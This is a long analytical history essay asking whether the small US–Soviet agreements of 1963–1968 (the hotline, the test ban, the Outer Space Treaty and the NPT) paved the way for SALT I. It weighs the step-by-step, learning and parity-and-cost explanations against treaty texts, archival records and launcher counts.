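# Did the small US–Soviet agreements of the 1960s lead to strategic arms limits?

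## The agreements of 1963 to 1972 and the question about cause

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over strategic arms, meaning the nuclear weapons with which each could strike the other's homeland and the missile defences built against them. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and produced two agreements, together known as SALT I, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The two governments had already made four smaller agreements between June 1963 and July 1968. They set up an emergency telegraph link between their capitals, stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground, promised to keep such weapons out of orbit and signed a treaty against their spread to other states.

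None of the four agreements removed a missile or a bomber from either side. The modest agreements came before the limits on missiles, but that order does not show that they led to the limits. Governments tend to sign easy agreements before hard ones, so the order would be the same whether the early agreements helped bring about the limits or made no difference.

### Four agreements that limited no missiles

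Diplomats signed the hotline agreement at Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) required each government to keep a teleprinter link working on its own territory and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The main line was a telegraph circuit from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English. The link was for emergencies. Analysts call such a step a confidence-building measure, meaning one that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon.

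In 1962 the United States had proposed the link together with advance notice of military movements, observation posts and exchanges of military missions. Of these, the Soviet government was willing to accept only the link without a plan for general disarmament, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA, 2025) in a declassified history of its work under President Lyndon Johnson. The agency was created in 1961 and had the main responsibility in Washington for finding ways to halt the arms race.

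The British, Soviet and American foreign ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement. Each party agreed not to carry out nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, or anywhere else if the explosion would spread radioactive debris beyond its borders (*Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests*, Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1964).

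Other underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on inspection. Western governments wanted inspectors on the ground to tell small explosions from earthquakes. In April 1963 they asked for seven visits a year, but the Soviet government would not allow more than three. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recorded that in 1968 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, resisted a ban on all tests because the commission needed underground explosions for the new Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles and for a missile defence system. The test ban therefore left room to develop some of the weapons that the SALT negotiators would have to deal with.

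The Outer Space Treaty followed on 27 January 1967. Its arms control clauses are in Article IV of the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States in Outer Space*. The parties promised not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, install them on the moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. They also agreed not to build military bases, test weapons or hold military manoeuvres on celestial bodies. The United States gave up little, since it had no military plans for nuclear weapons in space. Both countries kept their missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that a ballistic missile with a nuclear warhead may still pass through space on its way to a target.

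The Non-Proliferation Treaty was the largest of the four. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (1968) dates its signature to 1 July 1968 and its entry into force to 5 March 1970. Sixty-two countries signed on the first day. In Article I, which the IAEA Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985) reprints, the states that already had nuclear weapons promised not to transfer them to anyone. The other parties promised not to acquire them and to accept international safeguards on their nuclear material.

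In return, Article VI commits all parties to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race and on disarmament. It sets no numerical limits and no deadline, so the superpowers remained free to build as many weapons as they liked while they negotiated. In May 1968, American negotiators had tried to add the limitation and reduction of strategic missiles to the article, but Soviet negotiators had refused.

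### Missiles, defences and parity

SALT dealt chiefly with missiles that can travel from one superpower to the other. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) does so from a launcher on land. The later *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) sets the minimum range for an ICBM at 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the continental territories of the two countries. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can be fired from much closer. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads in flight.

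Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) allow one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. They matter for arms control because a country no longer needs more launchers to add warheads. If it puts three warheads instead of one on each of 100 missiles, it triples its warheads without building any new silos. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so limits on launchers are much easier to check than limits on warheads.

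Parity means rough equality of strategic forces, and whether it exists depends on what one counts. In September 1967 the US secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, still claimed American "superiority", measured by the explosive power each side could deliver. He conceded in the same speech that Soviet forces could inflict unacceptable damage on the United States in any war. The two countries were already equal, in a sense, in their ability to retaliate. ACDA officials had tried to get the word "superiority" removed from the speech.

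A similar quarrel broke out in Washington over a list of principles that the two governments discussed in late 1968. The Soviet side wanted "equal security" for both. The Pentagon asked to strike out "equal", fearing it might come to mean equal numbers. American officials settled on a promise that security would be "assured equally for both sides".

When the talks opened, the two arsenals were also growing in different ways. Garrity and Mahan write in *Nixon and Arms Control* that the Soviet Union was rapidly adding ICBMs and submarine launchers, while the United States had stopped adding launchers but was about to multiply its warheads with MIRVs. Equality in launchers would therefore not mean equality in warheads, and an agreement on one could leave the other unlimited.

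### What the two parts of SALT I limited

The permanent part of SALT I is the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty. The two governments gave up missile defence of their whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. They also agreed not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

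Summaries of the treaty sometimes get two points wrong. The limit of one site per country comes from a protocol of July 1974, not from the original text. The allowance of two large radars and eighteen smaller ones applied only to the site at the silo field. Around the capital, the treaty allowed six radar complexes, each no more than three kilometres across.

The other part, the *Interim Agreement on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1972), was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. It contains no figure for ICBMs. The parties undertook to start no additional fixed launchers on land after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those already under active construction. They also agreed not to convert launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones. An ICBM "ceiling" in a secondary source is therefore a count of the silos that existed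 or were being built, not a number from the treaty. For submarines, a protocol does set numbers:

| Limit in the protocol | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| SLBM launchers allowed without retiring others | 656 | 740 |
| Highest permitted number of SLBM launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Highest permitted number of modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

A country had to retire one older launcher for every new one it added above the figure in the first row, up to the figure in the second. The United States could add 54 launchers this way and the Soviet Union 210.

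In a unilateral statement on 17 May 1972, the Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, put forward a limit of 50 submarines and 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together. He claimed a right to build more Soviet submarines if the allies went beyond their existing programmes. The American delegate, Gerard Smith, rejected the reasoning on 24 May and again on the day of signature. The two sides never agreed to these figures, although some accounts give them as a further limit.

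Both agreements relied on national technical means, a state's own satellites and sensors, to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or hide forbidden activity from them, and neither side admitted inspectors. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would consider questions about compliance.

The Interim Agreement left wide gaps. The historian Pulcini notes in *The 1972 Moscow Summit* that it covered neither strategic bombers nor the number of warheads, so both countries could deploy MIRVs almost without restriction. The American delegation also withdrew its proposal to ban mobile land-based ICBMs, and the two sides never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile. Even so, the agreement was the first in which the superpowers accepted limits on the number of their strategic launchers.

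### The road to Moscow

The main dates run as follows.

- 21 January 1964: In a message to the disarmament conference in Geneva, Johnson proposed that the two countries explore a verified freeze on strategic missiles, bombers and defences. The Soviet government objected to the inspections.
- January to March 1967: Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to propose talks on strategic forces. Kosygin replied that Moscow would exchange views if the talks covered offensive and defensive weapons together. No date followed.
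- 23 to 25 June 1967: Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara argued that defences would drive both sides to build more missiles, and Kosygin was not ready to discuss it. The premier wanted to take up the Middle East and Vietnam first, according to Read, in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*.
- 1 July 1968: At the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Johnson announced that the two governments had agreed to begin talks on strategic arms.
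- 20 August 1968: Kosygin proposed that delegations meet in Geneva on 30 September. The same day, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the White House put off its announcement of a summit.
- 17 November 1969: SALT opened in Helsinki under Nixon. Later sessions alternated between Helsinki and Vienna.
- 20 May 1971: After months of secret exchanges between Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the two governments announced that they would pair an ABM agreement with limits on offensive weapons.
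- 26 May 1972: Nixon and Brezhnev signed both parts of SALT I in Moscow.

Johnson proposed the freeze on strategic forces less than six months after the test ban and three years before the Outer Space Treaty. The Outer Space and Non-Proliferation Treaties therefore cannot have given Washington the idea of limiting those forces, though they may have helped SALT in other ways. After Johnson announced that the two sides had agreed to talk, more than sixteen months passed before the first session in Helsinki. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia and a change of US president came in between.

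### Four meanings of "paved the way"

A writer who says that the small agreements paved the way for SALT may be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The boldest claim is that SALT could not have happened without the earlier agreements. Supporting it would require showing that SALT needed something only those agreements could supply. A record of Soviet or American leaders refusing to discuss strategic arms until they had one of the small treaties would help, if there were also grounds to think that nothing else would have changed their minds. If rivals elsewhere limited their weapons without taking small steps first, such steps are not a general requirement, although Washington and Moscow might still have needed them in the 1960s.

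A more limited claim is that the agreements made SALT happen sooner. Supporting it requires evidence that a government had been holding back and then moved because a small agreement had succeeded. The most obvious possible example is the announcement of 1 July 1968, which Johnson made at the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the two events may have been scheduled together only for show, so the letters Johnson and Kosygin exchanged that spring matter more than the ceremony. The argument also has to account for other influences on the timing. The State Department's Office of the Historian attributes the Soviet delay under Johnson to Moscow's insistence on linking arms talks to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East.

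The claim that the earlier agreements shaped the content of SALT I is easier to test, because the texts can be compared. The test ban lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Both parts of SALT I repeat that clause almost word for word, but lengthen the notice period from three months to six. Both also refer in their preambles to the parties' obligations under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These borrowings show some influence, but they are weak evidence that the earlier agreements shaped the limits themselves. Lawyers reuse clauses their governments have already accepted, and a familiar exit clause does not explain why the limit was 100 interceptors or 950 submarine launchers. Drafts or instructions showing that negotiators chose a limit, or a method of checking it, because of an earlier agreement would be much stronger evidence.

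Finally, the small agreements may have come before SALT without helping to cause it. Showing this takes more than a lack of proof for the other three claims. One would want evidence that the motives for SALT either already existed when the small agreements were made or arose later from something unrelated, and that the officials who decided on SALT did not draw on the earlier experience. The lack of any mention of that experience in the files is evidence only where the files are full enough that one would expect a mention. It is therefore reasonable evidence for much of the American side but poor evidence for the Soviet side, whose archives are far less open.

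More than one of these claims can be true. An agreement might have brought the talks forward by a year and supplied some of their wording without being necessary to them, and the hotline may not have had the same effect as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three rival explanations draw on these claims. In the step-by-step account, the small agreements helped make SALT possible, which requires the first claim or at least a strong form of the second. In the parity-and-cost account, SALT resulted from the growth of Soviet forces and the expense of the arms race, and would have happened without the small agreements, even if it borrowed clauses from them. In the shared-causes account, the same superpower interests produced both the small agreements and SALT, which would explain why one followed the other even if neither caused the other.

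## The case that the small agreements made SALT possible

In October 1962 the US and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By July 1968 they had concluded four agreements and announced that they would negotiate about their missiles. Supporters of the step-by-step account argue that the agreements helped bring the two governments from the crisis to the decision to negotiate.

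In his 2006 article "Progress Unseen: U.S. Arms Control Policy and the Origins of Détente, 1963–1968", the historian Hal Brands traces détente, the relaxation of tension that most people associate with Nixon and Brezhnev, to the years before Nixon took office. If he is right, SALT continued something already under way, and a history that starts in 1969 will miss some of SALT's causes.

The U.S. Department of State took a similar view when it published the Johnson administration's arms control papers. Its *Release of Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XI* (1997) lists among the volume's main themes the "significant progress" that Johnson's negotiators made towards later agreements. Johnson also seems to have seen the treaties as a series, since he called the outer space treaty the most important arms control development since the test ban.

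The officials' claim supports the step-by-step account less than it first appears to. The negotiations that later produced results include Johnson's exchanges with Moscow about missiles, which Nixon resumed. This continuity between missile talks could have existed without the Outer Space Treaty. The same officials listed the subjects on which Johnson's negotiators made less progress, including a verified freeze on strategic delivery vehicles, the item on the list that most resembles SALT.

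US–Soviet relations did not improve steadily under Johnson either. The Office of the Historian divides its volume on relations with the Soviet Union into periods, which it titles "Vietnam and the Deterioration of Relations" for most of 1965, "'Controlled' Freeze" for January 1966 to May 1967, and "Dead Center" for the year after that. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature during the "freeze", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty just after the "Dead Center" period.

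Supporters can argue that because the two governments signed treaties while they quarrelled over Vietnam, arms control had become something they could do in bad times. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* draws that lesson from the test ban, which showed that the rivals could "find common ground on nuclear issues" despite their hostility. But treaties that went ahead despite bad relations are poor evidence that signing them improved relations.

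### An arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, had worked out how minor steps might lead to major ones before any of the four agreements existed. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) summarises a talk in which he explained the idea to a disarmament group at Harvard that October. Each great power had organised itself to respond to the other's moves, and this habit drove the arms race. Osgood thought the same habit could also lead each side to answer the other's restraint with its own.

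Osgood called the method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, and published a book on it in 1962. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted the rules. As a procedure they come to this:

1. A government chooses a conciliatory step that would cost it little if the other side took advantage.
2. It announces the step in public beforehand, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of lowering tension, and invites the other side to do something in return.
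3. It takes the step without waiting for an answer.
4. If the other side responds, the next step carries a little more risk. If there is no response, the government keeps making modest gestures for a considerable time, even if a crisis breaks out elsewhere.

The steps should also vary in kind, from science and trade to disarmament, and the opponent should not be able to predict them. Osgood's rules call for inviting the opponent to reciprocate without making the step conditional on it. Under the criteria in the 1965 article *Unilateral Initiatives*, a step does not even count as genuine if a demand for reciprocal action comes before or after it.

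Acting first was meant to break a standoff in which each government waited for the other to concede something. Osgood thought GRIT might give negotiators the momentum they lacked, and did not intend it to replace negotiation. Matthew Bunn notes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that a step had to be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed. These requirements conflict because a suspicious government can dismiss almost any safe step as a trick, so Osgood wanted a long series of steps.

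In "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni looked for this pattern in the months after President John F. Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963. In the speech, Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The hotline agreement came five days after that. The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric tests while diplomats negotiated the test ban treaty.

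By autumn the exchange was slowing down, and Etzioni blamed the American side more than the Soviet one. Officials in Washington thought public hopes were too high, West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. Soviet leaders had also begun to offer their own initiatives. Washington had to either answer them, and perhaps lose control of the process, or let the new mood fade. Etzioni's evidence suggests that the method worked, and that the Kennedy administration stopped because it was working faster than officials liked.

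Bunn thinks Etzioni ended the story too soon, because similar exchanges continued under Johnson. The two governments made reciprocal cuts in the production of fissile material for weapons, in defence budgets and in troops in Central Europe. *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for ACDA, also lists the parallel announcements on fissile material among the limited agreements of 1962 to 1964, along with the test ban, the hotline and an understanding not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The later exchanges help the step-by-step account because they fill part of the gap between Kennedy's speech and the missile talks.

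Etzioni had only this one case, however, so he could not separate the effect of Kennedy's June 1963 speech from the effect of the Cuban crisis eight months earlier. The crisis had frightened both leaders and might have led them to compromise without any gesture from Kennedy. It is also hard to count the hotline agreement as a reply to the speech, because the United States had proposed the hotline in 1962. Negotiators had already worked on a test ban for years.

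It is also doubtful that anyone in the White House was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation specialist who credits GRIT with bringing the two rivals to the table, found Osgood's book listed in two boxes of Kennedy's papers. However, a man in Ann Arbor had sent one of the copies, and Kennedy may never have seen either. Conciliatory moves could have had the effects Osgood predicted even if Kennedy made them by instinct, but nobody in 1963 tried the full procedure, which called for a long run of planned and gradually larger steps.

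For SALT, the most serious objection is that the stakes were higher. Bidgood cites the scholar Wheeler, who points out that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who behaves well on small matters will still do so when it could gain more by cheating. The moves of 1963 closed off no important military option for either side. Limits on missiles and missile defences would do so, and Etzioni's evidence does not extend to them.

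### What officials and experts learned

Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, gave more weight to knowledge than to the mood between the two governments. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) argued that they had learned from dealing with each other, to different degrees in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. In some of these areas they had built up a regime, a set of rules and procedures around which their expectations had converged, but no regime covered the rivalry as a whole.

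According to Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, governments learned from such partial regimes what it takes to negotiate a security agreement, got used to reciprocity and gained some of the information needed to check compliance. Adler adds that the regimes encouraged the expectation that a crisis should not break off diplomacy. This experience might have helped with SALT. An American official who had argued over inspections for the test ban would have come to missile talks with a fair idea of how few inspectors Moscow would admit.

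McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, also finds that the rivals learned to cooperate by experiment. In one example, they reached a limited understanding between 1964 and 1966 about nuclear sharing in NATO, which opened the way to the broader Non-Proliferation Treaty. Moscow had objected fiercely to a proposed NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. It came to accept that consultation among the allies was not proliferation, once Washington held that it could not legally give up control of its weapons. But the understanding and the treaty were both about who would have nuclear weapons, so the understanding removed an obstacle to that particular treaty. To show the same for SALT, a historian would have to find an obstacle to missile limits that one of the small agreements removed.

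Nye's argument is hard to test because learning and regimes influence each other, so a lesson fits the theory whether officials drew it before or after a treaty. Only lessons from the agreements themselves support the step-by-step account, and leaders also learned from other events, above all the Cuban crisis. A government may also learn a better way to pursue an old aim without changing the aim. For instance, Soviet diplomats could have learned from the test ban how to bargain with Americans and still not have been persuaded that missile defences were dangerous.

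In 1965 the Soviet general Talenskii called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could still serve political ends. Another Soviet officer, Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin, warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament". Neither man's view shows what the Soviet government as a whole had learned by then.

Adler's own argument is about an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and a policy they want to promote. American scientists and strategists worked out most of the theory of arms control between about 1958 and 1960. They worried less about the number of weapons than about whether each side's forces could survive an attack and strike back, because a government that feared losing its missiles might fire them early. By the same reasoning, a missile defence could make war more likely. The journal *Daedalus*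 devoted an issue to arms control in autumn 1960, and an enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out.

Some of these experts could act on their ideas because they held official posts. Scientists such as Jerome Wiesner advised the president directly. The Committee of Principals, the senior officials who settled American arms control positions, was formed in August 1958, and ACDA in 1961. Osgood served on ACDA's social science advisory board from 1964 to 1971. Scientists also carried the theory to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A Soviet-American study group led by the chemist Paul Doty met for ten years from 1965. In Adler's account, the American government based its negotiating position on the experts' ideas, the ideas spread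 to the Soviet side, and the two governments wrote them into the ABM Treaty.

The dates make it hard to use Adler to support the step-by-step account. The small agreements did not create the theory, the Committee of Principals or ACDA, which all existed before the hotline agreement, but may have helped them survive. An agency with no treaties to negotiate tends to lose staff, money and the president's attention, and the test ban gave ACDA an early success. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, a former ACDA staff member uses the test ban talks to show what a small agency with direct access to the president could do. Adler also lists reasons the Soviets signed in 1972 that have little to do with experts, including fear of American technology and the hope of moving money to the civilian economy.

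Thomas Schelling, an economist and a founder of arms control theory, told a US House subcommittee in March 1969, eight months before SALT opened, that negotiating had helped change how Americans thought. He contrasted the businesslike prospects for talks with the "fantasy and pretense" about total disarmament at the start of the decade. Technology had forced part of the change, he said, and the rest came from ten years of thinking, writing, holding hearings, preparing budgets and "negotiating with allies and enemies". Negotiation is only one item in that list, and Schelling was describing only Americans, but his remark shows that a well-placed participant thought the experience had mattered.

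### Four mechanisms and the evidence each would leave

In these arguments, an early agreement could have helped produce SALT in four ways: by building trust, creating working habits and offices, establishing accepted ways to check compliance, and committing the governments by treaty to negotiate further. Historians have to look for evidence of each separately, because the governments might, for example, have gained skilled negotiators without coming to trust each other.

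Osgood and Etzioni chiefly had trust in mind. A government that sees its rival keep a small promise becomes readier to rely on a bigger one. If this happened, intelligence estimates and leaders' private conversations should show more confidence in the other side's good faith after 1963 than before, with its record under the test ban or the hotline agreement given as a reason. That confidence should then have affected a decision, perhaps by persuading a government to accept a risk it had previously refused. Friendly speeches are weak evidence, because a leader can make them for effect. Bloomfield and colleagues recognized in 1965 that Moscow might take a conciliatory line on disarmament as a tactic, with no intention of accepting serious controls. They expected lower tension to slow the arms competition, at least in the West, but could not say exactly how the two were related.

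If the small agreements helped SALT by creating working habits and offices, there should be evidence in staff lists and files. The people who negotiated the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty should reappear in the SALT delegations or in the committees that wrote the delegations' instructions, bringing old drafts and Soviet contacts with them. They should also have influenced the main decisions. If Nixon and Kissinger made those decisions without them, their presence in Helsinki would explain some of the wording of SALT I but not the bargain itself. American records are well suited to this test because the Office of the Historian has published a comprehensive collection of the Committee of Principals' papers for the Johnson years, along with documents on the origins of the missile talks.

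An accepted way of checking compliance could have helped make SALT possible even if neither side trusted the other. The 1963 test ban and SALT I both avoided the need for inspectors by leaving out what was hard to check from a distance. This similarity suggests a connection, but satellites would have been available to monitor SALT I in 1972 even without the test ban. Better evidence would be a memorandum in which officials cite the test ban as a reason to stop asking for inspectors, or a record of a Soviet negotiator accepting satellite monitoring because of an earlier agreement. Anyone arguing for the connection would also have to explain why Johnson's 1964 freeze proposal still called for inspections.

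The promise in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have led to SALT by giving states without nuclear weapons a claim on the superpowers, which would then have had to open talks or look as if they had cheated. If it did, letters and minutes from before July 1968 should show Soviet or American leaders agreeing to talks to win signatures for the treaty, or because other governments were pressing them. SALT opened in Helsinki four months before the treaty entered into force, so Article VI could have prompted the talks only as a political promise, not as a binding legal duty.

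## The case that parity and cost were enough

In January 1964, Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic forces. The United States then had about five times as many ICBM and SLBM launchers as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government refused. When SALT opened in November 1969, the two countries had almost exactly the same number of ICBMs. Supporters of the parity-and-cost account think this change explains most of what happened.

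The argument has three premises. A government that is behind will not accept a freeze, because a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. A government that is far ahead has little reason to bargain. Once the two forces are nearly equal and the next round of weapons looks expensive, both governments will prefer limits to a buildup that leaves neither better off. If these premises hold, the United States and the Soviet Union would have entered SALT even without the hotline, the test ban or the treaties that followed.

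That conclusion is harder to establish than the premises. All four small agreements were in place by the time Soviet missile forces came close to American ones, so nobody can observe what the two governments would have done at parity without them. Supporters of the account therefore need evidence about motives, showing that leaders refused or accepted talks because of force levels and money, and changed their positions when those changed.

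### Launchers and Soviet replies, 1963–1972

*US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946–1987* (Norris, Arkin and Cochran, 1987) counts the launchers each country had at the end of every year, including those under repair. This section pairs each year's figures with the Soviet response to American proposals that year.

| End of year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | US SLBMs | Soviet SLBMs | Soviet response during the year |
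|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 597 | 80 | 160 | 72 | Freeze not yet proposed |
| 1964 | 907 | 180 | 320 | 72 | Rejects Johnson's freeze |
| 1965 | 854 | 225 | 384 | 75 | Still no agreement on a freeze |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 | 560 | 78 | Shows interest, in December, in limiting offensive and defensive weapons together |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 | 656 | 87 | Agrees to exchange views, objects to American talk of "stability", sets no date |
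| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 | 656 | 138 | Agrees in June to negotiate |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 | 656 | 221 | Opens talks in November |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 | 656 | 317 | Favours an American proposal to limit ABMs to the two capitals |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,511 | 656 | 407 | Agrees in May to pair an ABM agreement with offensive limits |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 656 | 503 | Signs SALT I in May |

The Soviet figures rest on American intelligence, and the early ones are uncertain. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* for October 1963 puts the number of working Soviet ICBM launchers at 105 to 120, well above the 80 in the table. Its forecast for the middle of 1965, 250 to 350, was also too high. Later forecasts erred in the other direction. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a history of the agency's estimates, forecasts made in the 1960s tended to understate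 how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. By the end of the period the counts agree closely. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* gives 1,527 ICBM and 516 SLBM launchers for 1 October 1972.

These discrepancies do not change the broad pattern. The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, the year the Soviet ICBM force more than doubled. The two ICBM forces were level at the end of 1969. With submarine missiles included, the Soviet Union drew ahead during 1971, though it still had fewer of those missiles than the United States when SALT I was signed. Soviet replies became more favourable as the gap closed, which is what the parity-and-cost account predicts.

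### Soviet objections to a freeze

The freeze proposed in 1964 was a fallback after the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency failed to persuade the rest of the government to offer a 30 per cent cut in nuclear delivery vehicles. Officials expected the freeze to take three or four years to negotiate, and they never settled how to treat missile defences or how many new missiles each side could build as replacements.

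Soviet negotiators complained that the freeze would leave room for the proposed NATO nuclear force and that it did not cover tactical missiles. They held back further criticism until August 1964, when the American delegate, Ambassador Timberlake, described the inspections Washington wanted, which they called excessive. The agency's historian concluded that the Soviet Union was unwilling to accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority.

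This is an American reading of Soviet motives, and the same history includes evidence that counts against it. The Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, privately hinted that something might be possible if the Americans dropped their inspection demands. He made no counterproposal and may only have been probing. But if the hint was sincere, the demand for inspections was a bigger obstacle in 1964 than Soviet military inferiority. By 1969 Soviet forces had grown and Washington had also stopped insisting on inspectors, so comparing those two years cannot show which change mattered more.

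The exchanges of early 1967 help separate them. Johnson's letter to Kosygin sought a stable balance that each side could verify as far as possible by its own national means. Kosygin's reply, which the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* dates to 27 February, was cooperative in tone. But the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, a much less friendly accompanying statement.

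Gromyko accused the United States of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation. He argued that this stability was in practice a spiral, in which one country built up offensive missiles, the other strengthened its defences in response, and the first treated those defences as a reason to build more missiles. He proposed "equally to ensure the security of each side" by cutting offensive missiles to strictly limited numbers.

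The complaint had some basis. On 14 March, Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of ACDA, told the Committee of Principals that a freeze would leave the United States with a clear lead in ICBMs and the Soviet Union with the advantage in medium-range missiles and missile defences. He gave this balance as a reason to stop the arms race then. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to maintain American superiority, while McNamara doubted that anyone could usefully define "superiority".

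Nine days later, Thompson gave Gromyko a proposal to open talks in Moscow on 12 April. In it, Washington disclaimed any wish to freeze an advantage for either side and offered to rely on each country's own intelligence to check compliance. The Soviet government, with fewer than 701 ICBMs against more than 1,000 American ones, did not reply, even though Washington had dropped the inspectors that Tsarapkin had objected to. This is the best support in the American record for the claim that the weaker side will not agree to freeze its inferiority.

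The Soviet position does not prove that Moscow had to match the American force before it would sign anything. Moscow was also linking arms talks to Vietnam and the Middle East, and Gromyko had proposed reaching equal limits through cuts by the stronger country rather than a buildup by the weaker one. Moscow might have accepted an offer of equal numbers in 1967. Washington never made one, although some officials drafted a proposal that went part of the way.

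### What Washington would offer while it was ahead

Foy Kohler, a deputy under secretary of state, prepared the paper in September 1967 with Fisher's agreement. It had three main terms:

- Neither country would add strategic missile launchers, including medium-range ones, beyond those already working or under construction.
- Each could deploy at most 1,000 anti-missile launchers.
- If the Soviet Union reduced its medium-range, intermediate-range and submarine missile launchers to a combined 656, the American figure, the United States would cut its 1,054 ICBM launchers to match the Soviet total, counting silos under construction.

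The third term would have given the Soviet Union equality in ICBMs two years before it achieved this by building more of them. But Moscow would have had to give up a lot in return. Most of the missiles it would have had to dismantle were of shorter range and threatened America's allies, not the United States. From then on, it could have added a submarine missile only by giving up one of those. The government took no formal action on the paper, and ACDA's history does not record anyone showing it to a Soviet official.

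The paper shows that the idea of trading away the American lead was circulating among senior officials before Soviet forces had caught up, but nobody adopted it, so it cannot establish what Johnson would have accepted. Its circulation still counts against the premise that a country well ahead sees no need to bargain, as does the fact that Johnson was the one asking for talks. At the time of the January 1964 proposal, the United States had more than seven ICBMs for every Soviet one.

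A supporter of the account can repair its premise by narrowing it to say that the stronger country may well want an agreement, but only on terms that protect its lead. Most of the American record fits this version. In spring 1968 the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to a draft proposal because they thought any agreement had to maintain overall American superiority in numbers and leave the services free to modernise. William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, objected to the same draft because he thought the Soviet government would believe it heavily favoured the United States. Johnson settled the matter by leaving any proposal out of his letter to Kosygin on 30 April.

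The Soviet government thus agreed in June to negotiate before it had seen American terms. The terms Johnson approved for planning in August would have frozen land-based launchers and missile submarines while the United States still led in both ICBMs and SLBMs. They specified equal numbers only for missile defences. If the Soviet delegation had heard these terms that autumn, Gromyko could have repeated the 1967 complaint almost unchanged.

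The historian James Cameron gives a domestic reason for this caution in "First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969", a chapter of *The Double Game*. Johnson and McNamara had expected Moscow to concede nuclear superiority to the United States. When it did not, the White House could not agree to talks based on parity because it feared the political consequences at home. In this account, an American president had to be able to admit parity in public, and the number of Soviet silos only partly made that possible.

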